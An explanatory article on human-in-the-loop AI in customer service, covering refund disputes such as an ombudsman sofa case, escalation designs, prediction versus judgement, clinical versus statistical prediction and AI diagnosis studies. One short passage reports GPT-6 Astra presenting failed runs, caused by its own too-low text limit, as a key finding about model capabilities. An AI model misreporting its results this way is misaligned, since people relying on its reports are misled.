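# Human-in-the-loop AI in service industries: human input, and who interprets and decides

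## How people and AI share service work

In human-in-the-loop AI, a person supplies, checks, corrects or takes over part of what an AI system does. In service industries, the system usually runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. It answers customers, drafts replies for staff, or recommends what to do about a claim or complaint. Shops, banks, insurers, clinics, schools and taxi companies use some version of it. Unlike a chatbot that only talks, an AI agent carries out several steps of a task itself, such as discussing a problem with a customer and then issuing the refund. Companies often call their human staff "agents" too, so "service worker" is a clearer name for a person who serves customers.

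Most research on human-in-the-loop AI covers autopilots, robotics and medical imaging, where a machine's errors are fairly well defined and a person corrects them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, point out that customer service is different because a failure can leave the customer angry as well as with an unsolved problem.

### What marks service work

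Sampson and Froehle (2006), in *Foundations and Implications of a Proposed Unified Services Theory*, define a service as production that depends on inputs from individual customers. A factory controls most of what enters its production line, but a service firm has to work with whatever the customer brings, which may be a blurred photograph or a vague account of a pain.

Cases therefore vary, and Frei (2006), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Efficiency and Service*, sorts the variation into five kinds. Customers arrive at different times and ask for different things. They differ in ability (some patients describe their symptoms better than others) and in effort (some accountants give the auditor tidier files than others). They also disagree about what good treatment is, so a waiter who introduces himself by first name pleases some diners and annoys others. A firm can reduce the variation,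 as a restaurant does with a menu, or accommodate it, which usually means paying experienced staff to adapt on the spot. Frei lists automation and self-service among the cheaper ways to accommodate customers. Language models widen that option considerably because they can respond to requests in customers' own words, where older systems offered a list of buttons.

Service quality also includes how the customer was treated. Researchers who study complaints distinguish between a fair outcome, a fair procedure and fair personal treatment. Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Satisfaction with Complaint Handling in Services*, pooled 60 studies and found that customers' satisfaction with how a complaint was handled depended most on the outcome, then on treatment, and only weakly on procedure. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint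 Handling and Customer Responses*, also found that outcome mattered most for satisfaction with how a single complaint was handled. But treatment mattered slightly more for overall satisfaction with the firm, which is the main source of loyalty. These rankings are approximate because customers have trouble telling the categories apart. For example, a generous refund can feel like a friendly act.

Still, a firm can solve a problem and leave the customer displeased. In August 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. When an AI agent took over standard enquiries under human supervision, repeat contact (customers returning with the same problem within seven days) barely changed, but customers' ratings of those chats fell substantially. Customers rated only 17% of all chats in the experiment, though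 the share was similar with and without the AI.

### A damaged sofa, from message to payment

An ordinary refund dispute contains most of the steps that people and AI might divide between them. One example is *DRN-5848878*, a 2025 ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against lenders and other financial firms. Miss C looked at furniture in a shop and bought it for around £3,400 with a loan from V12 Retail Finance. Within two days of delivery, she reported that one armrest was flatter than the other, a lumbar support sat too high and one seat leaned into its neighbour, along with several similar differences. She wanted to return the sofa for a full refund, and she also said the delivery had damaged her property.

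The shop then sent a technician to collect facts. The technician reported no faults, although Miss C said the technician had agreed aloud that there were some. The shop may never have received the inspector's photographs of the damage to her property.

The next step was interpretation, which means working out what a case is about and what the facts mean for this customer. Here that meant judging whether a flat armrest was a defect or normal variation in leather furniture, and which rules applied. Miss C relied partly on a 14-day right to cancel, but that right covers certain distance sales, and she had visited the shop. She did have 30 days to reject goods that failed to match the contract.

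The rule alone could not settle whether they had failed. UK law requires quality that a reasonable person would find satisfactory, and the ombudsman, Simon Wingfield, accepted that a new sofa should be free of even minor defects. He still had to judge how uneven two seats could be before the difference was a defect. "I'm not a furniture expert, and neither is V12," Wingfield wrote, and he admitted that he did not know the acceptable tolerances for such products. An upholsterer might well know them. This is applied knowledge, the often unwritten know-how that people gain from doing the work and use to fit a rule to a case. More detailed rules do not remove the need for it. According to the European Union's *Guarantees*, a buyer who finds a defect within a year of delivery need not prove that it was there from the start. That rule covers when a defect arose, but not whether an uneven seat is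 a defect.

A decision is a choice about what to do, including how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. V12 had little evidence about the sofa, so it had to risk either refunding a sound one or refusing to refund a faulty one. It refused the refund, and Wingfield found this fair because Miss C had no independent report and had not accepted the shop's offer of an independent inspection. Wingfield stressed that something might still be wrong with the sofa. The final payment was £100, for the delivery damage.

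Other sofa disputes ended differently. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4341129*, the retailer's report found no manufacturing fault, but the customer's independent inspection found the same sofa to be of unsatisfactory quality. An investigator preferred the independent report and recommended a refund of every payment, plus the cost of the report and of the van used to return the sofa. The lender objected. Even when it is clear that a customer may reject a sofa, someone must still decide how much the customer should receive. In *DRN-3606007*, Graham (2022) ordered a lender to return 20% of each monthly instalment and a £1,000 deposit with 8% interest, and to pay £150 for an inspection and £100 for distress. The lender kept the other 80% of the instalments because the customer had had the use of the furniture, a share that inspecting the upholstery could not have determined.

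Engineers divided work in similar ways long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four functions separately and to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Interpretation falls mostly under analysis. Commercial products can now perform the last function in some cases. For example, Amazon's customer-service AI agents can process refunds, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Analysis has become harder in one respect. According to Modern Retail (2026), shops have begun to receive damage photographs that shoppers appear to have generated with AI, and must weigh quick refunds against checks that may put off honest customers.

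### Where a person can enter

People can influence how a case is handled before it arises. They write the rules, which on Taobao were decision trees with set replies and recommended actions. They also supply examples and annotations. An annotation is a judgement that a person records about an example so that an AI system can learn from it or be tested on it. An upholsterer who marked which old complaint photographs showed real defects would be annotating, and would make some of their unwritten knowledge available to software.

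During the service, a person can answer the customer, approve a refund that the AI proposes, or take over the conversation. Passing a case from an AI system to a person is called escalation, and customers sometimes demand it. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must by law try to connect customers who ask for a person to one within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

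Review and appeal come afterwards. Miss C's complaint went from the shop to the lender, then to an investigator and an ombudsman, and she could still have gone to court. Human work at this stage can also inform the earlier stages. The Furniture and Home Improvement Ombudsman's *What retailers need to know about damage to property during delivery* tells shops to question the driver, check the delivery photographs, offer fair compensation where liability is clear, and record the outcome for training.

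### Four common arrangements

**AI suggests and a person replies.** *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the travel company Airbnb with 40 service workers and more than 5,000 cases. When a customer writes in, the system searches a store of policies, guides, past cases and booking details, and a language model drafts two possible replies. The service worker compares them, decides whether to use one, and answers the customer. The worker also records which draft was better, whether they used it and why, how relevant the retrieved documents were, and what knowledge was missing, including good practices that nobody had written down. Engineers then retrain the system on these records. The worker decides what each reply says, but the model may interpret the case first, as it would in a draft telling Miss C that slight differences are normal in leather furniture.

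**AI replies and a person supervises.** On Taobao, the AI agent conducted the chat while a named service worker watched on a separate screen and remained responsible for the result. Because one person cannot follow many chats closely, Alibaba added a second program to track them and flag those at risk of failing. The worker took over a chat and finished it when the program flagged it or when the worker chose to step in. The AI therefore interpreted and decided by default, and human judgement was used only if the worker or the program detected a problem.

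**Cases are sorted between AI and people.** Taobao combined this sorting with supervision. Software first identified which chats were standard enough for the AI agent, and service workers handled the rest alone. Fewer than 10% of chats went to the AI agent at the time.

A firm can also sort cases by the AI's confidence. If the estimated chance that the AI's answer is correct falls below a set level, called the hand-over threshold, the case goes to a person. OpenAI (2026), which sells the models used, describes a similar approach at the furniture retailer Wayfair. The system makes high-confidence corrections to product listings and notifies the supplier, but the supplier must first confirm any low-confidence or high-risk changes.

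Work can move between the groups. For requests from suppliers, Wayfair measures how often the AI's recommendation matches the staff member's final decision. Once a type of request reaches a set rate of agreement, the firm can switch it from "co-pilot" to "autopilot". Agreement is a convenient but imperfect test. An AI that copies the staff's mistakes will pass it, and if staff see the recommendation before they decide, they may sometimes just go along with it.

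**AI gathers information and a person decides.** For Miss C, an AI system would ask for photographs, the delivery date and the loan agreement, put them in order, and pass the file to someone who judges the claim. The insurer Travelers has automated the gathering on a large scale. After a car accident, a voice assistant answers questions about the policy, collects the details and files the claim, while claims staff concentrate on complex cases, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI does not say whether a person decides each of the simpler claims. If those decisions are automatic, this is a sorting arrangement instead. Whoever chooses the questions the AI asks also partly determines what the person deciding the claim will know.

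In practice firms mix these designs. Van Riel, Tabatabaei and colleagues (2025), in *A new competitive edge*, distinguish more broadly between giving AI and people different parts of a task and having both work on the same part. The task is divided when AI gathers information and a person decides. If AI drafts a reply for a person, both work on the same part, and it is harder to say afterwards whose judgement prevailed.

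### Two claims, and two views against them

A common argument is that service AI improves when people give it good input, and that people should keep interpreting, deciding and applying knowledge themselves. These two claims need separate evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) comes close to making both. It describes a technical-support system that asks its human operators for knowledge missing from its runbooks, the written procedures for handling incidents. The operators teach the system and stay accountable for the results.

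Zhao and colleagues defend a version of the claim that service AI improves when people give it better examples, annotations and written rules. Researchers can test this claim by changing the human input and measuring the system's performance.

The claim about human roles is that people should interpret and decide, and should supply applied knowledge when a case needs it. Berman (2026) agrees in *Why AI Makes Customer Service Worse*, arguing that efficient algorithms cannot replace human empathy and judgement. Van Riel and colleagues likewise expect people to contribute creativity, empathy and adaptability, and AI to contribute speed and pattern detection. Whether people should have these roles depends partly on the factual question of who does the work better, and partly on accountability, which a comparison of error rates cannot settle.

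The claim that human input improves AI and the claim that people should interpret and decide can each be true without the other. If upholsterers annotated sofa photographs so well that the AI learned to judge defects better than any claims handler, the first claim would be true, and that would weaken the case for leaving interpretation to people. Wayfair's route from co-pilot to autopilot follows this logic, using staff decisions as the standard that lets the software work with less of their help. Alternatively, service workers' annotations might add nothing because each new general model improves more than any local feedback could achieve. People might still be the right ones to decide on Miss C's refund, either because they judge hard cases better or because a customer should have someone to hold responsible.

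Two views dispute the claim about roles. One is that AI should take over every step it does better than people, including interpretation and decisions. The other is that human review is often nominal, because the person in the loop lacks the time, information or authority to change the AI's recommendation.

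## The case for leaving interpretation and decisions to people

One argument for keeping decisions with people rests on the distinction that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) draw between prediction and judgement in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Prediction uses available information to estimate something unknown, such as how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Judgement, as they define it, means finding out how much each possible outcome matters. They argue that recent advances in AI have made predictions easy to obtain, while judgement still requires a human understanding of the situation.

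For example, a bank that is certain whether a credit card transaction is legitimate or fraudulent will approve or refuse it accordingly. An uncertain bank also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest cardholder and how bad it would be to let a thief's purchase through.

### One fraud estimate, two decisions

The same reasoning applies to refunds. Suppose a customer says that a parcel worth 80 euros never arrived, and an AI system estimates the probability p that the claim is fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the shop Y, here 80 euros. Refusing an honest customer costs X, mostly in lost future business. On average, paying therefore costs pY and refusing costs (1 − p)X. The shop should refuse only if pY is larger than (1 − p)X, which rearranges to:

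p > X / (X + Y)

For a regular customer whose loss would cost the shop 300 euros, the cut-off is 300/380, or 0.79. For an occasional customer whose loss would cost 20 euros, it is 20/100, or 0.20. If the AI estimates a 30% chance of fraud for both, paying either customer costs 24 euros on average. Refusing costs an average of 210 euros for the regular customer and 14 for the occasional one, so the shop should pay the first and refuse the second.

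If better prediction let the AI give a probability of 5% or 95% instead of 30%, the shop would treat both customers alike. But some claims will stay near 30% however good the model is, because nobody photographed the doorstep.

In the economists' formal model, judgement matters even when the facts are certain, because the decision-maker does not yet know what an action is worth. For example, a hotel guest complains of noise, which is equally likely to come from the air conditioning or the neighbours. A voucher is worth 10 to the hotel whatever the cause. Moving the guest is worth 30 if it is the right remedy for that cause and −20 if it is not, and for each cause a move has a 40% chance of being right. Without further thought, moving the guest is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 0 on average, so the hotel sends the voucher.

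An AI that identifies the cause with certainty doesn't improve the result by itself, because a move is still worth 0 on average for either cause and the voucher is still the better choice. Suppose a manager can work out whether a move is the right remedy for a given cause, but the delay reduces the value of the result by a fifth. Without the AI, this effort yields at most 9.6, less than the voucher, because the manager may be thinking about the wrong cause. With the AI, the manager considers only the actual cause, and the result is 0.8 × (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10) = 14.4, which is more than the voucher.

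Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgement raise each other's value unless judgement is very quick. If it is, a person can think through every possibility in advance, and the two become substitutes. They also show that human judgement becomes more valuable as AI learns to identify more of the possible situations.

However, that conclusion refers to humans only because the economists assume, in a footnote, "that only humans can do judgment". The algebra would be the same if a second program supplied the payoffs. Gans has kept a similar starting point since. According to Kasy (2026), in *Review Microeconomics of AI*, Gans's new textbook treats AI as a source of information and focuses throughout on human decision-makers.

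The argument also supports only part of the claim about human roles. Much of a service worker's interpretation, such as telling a tear from a shadow in a photograph, counts as prediction in this scheme. Agrawal and colleagues treat medical scans the same way. A machine might predict a 66.6% chance that a liver mass is benign. Judgement begins with deciding how much a biopsy, or doing nothing, would be worth if the mass is benign and if it isn't. The researchers leave open whether the radiologist or someone later in the chain should make that judgement. Similarly, a shop manager could set X once in the refund policy, leaving the service worker no judgement to make.

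### Whether AI could learn the costs

In 2019 the three economists wrote that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, AI had no way to work out payoffs that exist in people's heads. But past decisions give some evidence of those payoffs. Under the refund rule, a worker who refuses a claim acts as if X were below pY/(1 − p). For an 80-euro claim with a 30% chance of fraud, that is about 34 euros. If staff pay 80-euro claims when the chance of fraud is 45% and refuse them when it is 50%, they act as if X were between about 65 and 80 euros. From thousands of records, software could estimate how X varies with a customer's history or the kind of complaint.

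Some people are already trying to teach AI judgement from people's past choices. Every's *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026) describes an AI copy editor that Dan Shipper is training on past suggestions from a human editor, Kate Lee.

Refund records are less reliable for estimating X than they look, because they show how staff acted but not the consequences of their mistakes. If a shop paid staff bonuses for refusing refunds, software would infer too low an X and keep refusing honest customers. The calculation also assumes that staff saw the same fraud estimate as the software. A firm could instead measure how much refused customers spend afterwards, which would turn part of X into another prediction. But with either method, and however good the models become, someone still has to decide whether the shop should count the distress of an honest customer who would have come back anyway.

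Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are more cautious in their later work about whether AI complements judgement. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), they model tools that replace the skills of carrying out a task, and find that such tools may or may not complement judgement, depending on the type of judgement. One type is "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process. A service worker uses it when they notice that half the week's complaints come from one badly worded delivery email.

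Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two ways to train a firm's AI. The firm can train it only to estimate probabilities and apply the costs of errors afterwards, or it can build those costs into the training. Gans recommends keeping the costs out of the training when a firm's aims may shift. A shop handling refunds could then raise X before Christmas without retraining the AI. But this works only if people apply the right cut-off to the AI's estimate. Where they do this badly, as research on people working with AI has found, building the costs in can give better results. A hurried worker who reads 30% as "probably honest" and always pays would make the wrong choice for every customer with an X of 20 euros. In that case, people might still choose X while software decided the claims.

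*Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) shows that training an AI for the highest overall accuracy is generally not best, because people check its predictions and combine them with other information. A shop might prefer a fraud detector that is good at judging the claims its staff cannot check, even if it makes more errors on claims they could settle with a phone call.

None of this is a defence of human work for its own sake. In the interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb agrees with the hosts' criticism of the idea that augmentation is good and automation is bad.

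### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The case for human interpretation rests more on applied knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". An upholsterer may recognize a faulty seat from normal leather by pressing on it, without knowing how to explain the difference. The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain why computers had taken over routine calculation but not work that needs common sense and flexibility. He argued that programmers could not write rules for skills that nobody could put into words.

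Machine learning has weakened that explanation. Recognising a face was one of Polanyi's own examples, and Agrawal and colleagues use it to show how software can learn from labelled pictures without anyone writing the rules. Autor accepts much of this. His essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class* (2024) argues that AI can support expert judgement by combining formal rules with experience drawn from examples. He hopes that more workers could then take on decisions that doctors, lawyers and other highly trained experts now make. He still expects them to need a grounding in the work, because a tool that helps a trained person can be dangerous when an untrained person uses it. This supports having people work with AI, but whether they decide better than AI alone is an empirical question.

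Some knowledge concerns a single case, so past examples cannot supply it. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), stressed how much economic life depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". In the sofa dispute, Miss C said the technician had agreed aloud that there were faults, but the technician's report recorded none. Software or a person reading only the report would miss that conversation. Private information is an advantage to whoever has it, and a service worker at a distant call centre may have no more of it than the software. Firms can also write more of it down, as Airbnb did when it asked service workers to record what knowledge its system lacked.

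People have a firmer advantage in learning on the job. The research organisation Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* for July (Epoch AI, 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. New models do still get better at games. In *The Epoch Brief* for October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. For a service firm, the difference matters when a new product starts failing in an unfamiliar way. An experienced worker may recognise the pattern by the tenth call, whereas someone may have to describe it to the software.

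### Work that is hard to check

Interpretations and decisions also tend to be hard for a computer to grade. A program can check whether a refund was calculated correctly, but it can less easily check whether a reply was fair to an angry customer. Standard AI tests mostly cover tasks like the refund. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which limits them to clean tasks with definite answers. It proposes testing AI on people's actual work instead.

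Epoch AI has since done this with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The researchers graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement.

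GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results of an experiment it ran on other models. It had set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, but it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A service system would make a similar mistake if it treated a gap in its order records as evidence that a customer had never bought anything.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities.

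These studies are indirect evidence about services, because the tasks came from a research organisation and involved no customers. A model that falls short of Epoch's standard might still handle a refund as well as a service worker, who might make mistakes too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who study the limits on AI's effects, make a broader version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. But they also criticise people who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that holds back progress.

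Better models could weaken this reason for human roles more than any other. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models automate substantially more of this work than their predecessors.

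In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though simple errors are no longer the main reason. Mollick's definition leaves out dealing with other people, which is a large part of service work.

### What a customer is owed

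Another argument is about what a firm owes the person whose case it decides, and it would hold even if AI interpreted cases and weighed mistakes better than anyone. In the refund example, two honest customers with the same 30% fraud estimate receive opposite answers because one of them spends more. That policy is best for the shop, but X measures only the shop's loss. The refused customer loses 80 euros and is accused of fraud. A more accurate fraud estimate would not settle whether a shop may treat people this way, because that is a moral question.

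The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A service worker who refuses a refund is also a customer and knows what a refusal is like, while software is never a customer. They were writing mainly about criminal justice, and their argument is weaker when only a parcel or a sofa is at stake, though less so when an insurer refuses to pay for an operation.

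Another objection to handing decisions to AI is political. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the pursuit of autonomous AI tends to concentrate power and decision-making in "an engineering elite". If a single setting in an AI system replaces the discretion of several hundred service workers, whoever controls that setting decides for all their customers. Strict head-office rules can do the same without AI, so the objection is partly to central control in general.

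Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, finds the usual grounds for a right to human judgement weak. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) suggests that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The reasons behind a human decision can be as hard to inspect as a program's. People can also be biased, and a customer gains little from having a worker decide if the worker refuses them because of their accent.

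Huq's objection is strong against a rule that people must make every decision, but weaker against a right to have a person reconsider one. If customers are owed a person who is accountable for the result, AI could still decide first and a person could hear the appeal. Miss C got something similar when an ombudsman reviewed the lender's refusal. Such a right is worth having only if the person hearing the appeal has the time, information and authority to overturn the decision.

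## The case for giving AI every step it does better

Other people see no reason to reserve any kind of step for humans in advance. They think a firm should test whether a person or an AI does each step better for the price, from looking up an order to deciding a refund, and assign it accordingly.

A less accurate party can be the better choice if it costs less per decision. Suppose an AI system costs 0.50 euros per refund claim and gets 6% of claims wrong, while a service worker costs 5 euros per claim and gets 4% wrong. If a mistake costs the shop 100 euros on average, the AI costs 0.50 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.50 euros per claim and the worker costs 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9 euros, so the AI should decide. If a mistake costs 300 euros, the totals are 18.50 and 17 euros, so the worker should decide. The totals are equal when a mistake costs 225 euros. On this view, people should decide the claims where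 mistakes are expensive, but only as long as they make fewer mistakes than the AI.

### Experts against formulas

The evidence for this view is older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert forms an opinion from the facts, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical method, someone applies a formula or table that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

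*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several of the early comparisons. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as their age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades from test scores, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

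Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. He scored one for the experts, but it turned out to be a tie, so the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies on health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies in which formulas were clearly better, 8 in which experts were clearly better, and 64 in which the two were about equal. A clear difference meant, for example, 60% of predictions correct against 50%. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count for the formula because it usually costs less, which would give it 128 of the 136.

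In most of these studies the experts had more information than the formula, and they never had less. Their experience and training made little or no difference to how they compared with it, which counts against the claim that people should keep making the decisions because of their applied knowledge. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they do not suggest a field where experts do better.

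In an address to fellow psychologists, Meehl granted that clinicians have unique powers because they are organisms like their clients, but he thought straight prediction was a poor place to show them. A service worker might likewise be very good at calming a frightened customer but no better than a formula at spotting fraud.

People also supplied some of the information that went into the formulas. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the psychologist Phyllis Wittman scored patients on 30 items, some of which were impressions of character that psychiatrists often formed in their daily work. Her scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52%. The formula combined people's interpretations of each patient. A shop could similarly have a service worker rate how badly a sofa sags and how well the customer's story fits the photographs,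 then use a formula to estimate the chance that the claim is sound. Meehl's evidence therefore challenges human prediction more than human interpretation.

### When to ignore the formula

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor breaks a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that nobody would have thought to include them in it, but one would almost certainly keep the professor at home.

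A claim for a missing parcel might involve a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the software doesn't have. Suppose the software puts the chance of fraud at 80%, but a service worker has just heard that the delivery van caught fire on the customer's street. The worker should pay the claim. A feeling that the customer sounds honest wouldn't justify overriding the software, because many dishonest customers sound honest too.

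People seem to have trouble telling the two apart. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had information that the formula lacked, so they could have beaten it by noticing broken legs. They rarely beat it, perhaps because they missed the real broken legs or saw others that weren't there. Real ones may also be too rare to change an average, though they still matter to customers like the one whose parcel burned.

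Language models narrow this exception. Burgess's count could not take account of a news report, but a language model can read about the van fire if the firm gives it access to the news. It still cannot use a fact that nobody records, such as what the technician told Miss C.

Many professionals told Grove and Meehl that there was no need to argue over experts and formulas because the two complement each other. Grove and Meehl replied that this avoids the practical question of how to combine the facts about one person into one prediction. If the formula predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the psychiatrist disagrees, the parole board still has to choose which prediction to use.

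### An AI that asks its own questions

The old formulas needed people to turn a messy case into numbers first. Recent AI can do much of that work itself. Medical diagnosis is a demanding test of this ability because a patient arrives with a vague complaint, and someone has to work out what to ask, what the answers mean and which tests are worth doing.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of such a test, which the company's researchers also published in *Science*. Their system, MAI-DxO, gathers information in stages, whereas most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers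 the results and orders more if needed, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

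*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier round of the research worked. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, had the full case file and released a finding only when asked for it. If a requested result was not in the file, the Gatekeeper generated a plausible made-up one, because in early trials the reply "not available" had revealed that the question was off track. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment. The researchers also estimated the cost of every test.

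MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency.

In one simulated case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols confirmed this, bringing the total cost to $795. The computing cost about 15 cents per case.

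Choosing that question is interpretation, and service workers do something similar. Before sending a technician, someone handling Miss C's complaint about leaning seats might ask whether the floor under the sofa is level. The Microsoft results make it hard to argue that this kind of work needs a person.

They are weaker evidence of how well AI would do with a patient in the room. The Gatekeeper answered in clear clinical language, but a real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. Someone had also already examined the patient and recorded the findings. None of the 304 hard cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. A shop that tested a fraud detector only on fraudulent claims would have the same problem.

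The physicians also worked alone, though in practice a generalist might send a difficult case to a specialist. And a correct diagnosis does not guarantee good treatment. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School have tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases. It matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But the model's task was to give a second opinion. Gustavo Carneiro, who researches AI at the University of Surrey, stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that giving a second opinion differs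 from making decisions in real time or managing a patient's care.

### The economics of exceptions

If AI takes the ordinary cases, people may still handle the exceptions. Luis Garicano's economics paper *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why firms might divide work among people in a similar way. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, so teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful. Firms instead have most workers learn the common problems and pass the rest to specialists. The drawback is that specialists must spend time hearing about each problem and helping with it.

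Suppose service workers escalate a share e of their cases, and each escalated case takes h of a specialist's time for every unit of time a worker spends on an average case. The number of workers one specialist can support is:

1 / (e × h)

If a worker spends ten minutes on each case and escalates a quarter of them, and the specialist needs two minutes for each escalated case, then e is 0.25 and h is 0.2. One specialist can support 20 workers. In an hour, those workers handle 120 cases and escalate 30, which take the specialist the full hour. If AI helps the workers settle more cases themselves, so that e falls to 0.10, one specialist can support 50 workers.

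However, the AI will probably settle the easiest of the escalated cases first. If the remaining ones take four minutes each instead of two, h rises to 0.4 and one specialist can support only 25 workers. For every 100 cases, the specialist's work has fallen from 25 × 2 = 50 minutes to 10 × 4 = 40 minutes. The AI has removed 60% of the escalations but only 20% of the work. A firm that cut its specialists by 60% would leave the rest with twice as much work as they had time for.

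*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model with this kind of hierarchy. It compares autonomous AI, which can handle cases itself or help others with exceptions, with AI that can only advise a person as a "co-pilot". Output is higher with autonomous AI, partly because a firm can still use it as a co-pilot when that works better, while a firm with only a co-pilot has to put a person on every case.

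Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whose time becomes more valuable when software handles a huge number of routine cases and leaves them the exceptions. Co-pilots benefit the least knowledgeable, who can get help without waiting for a specialist. In this model, a law requiring a person to approve every AI reply would favour novices but reduce total output.

The specialist could also be an AI. If an AI system knew more about upholstery than anyone at the shop, staff could talk to customers and refer difficult cases to it.

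### Skills that tests miss

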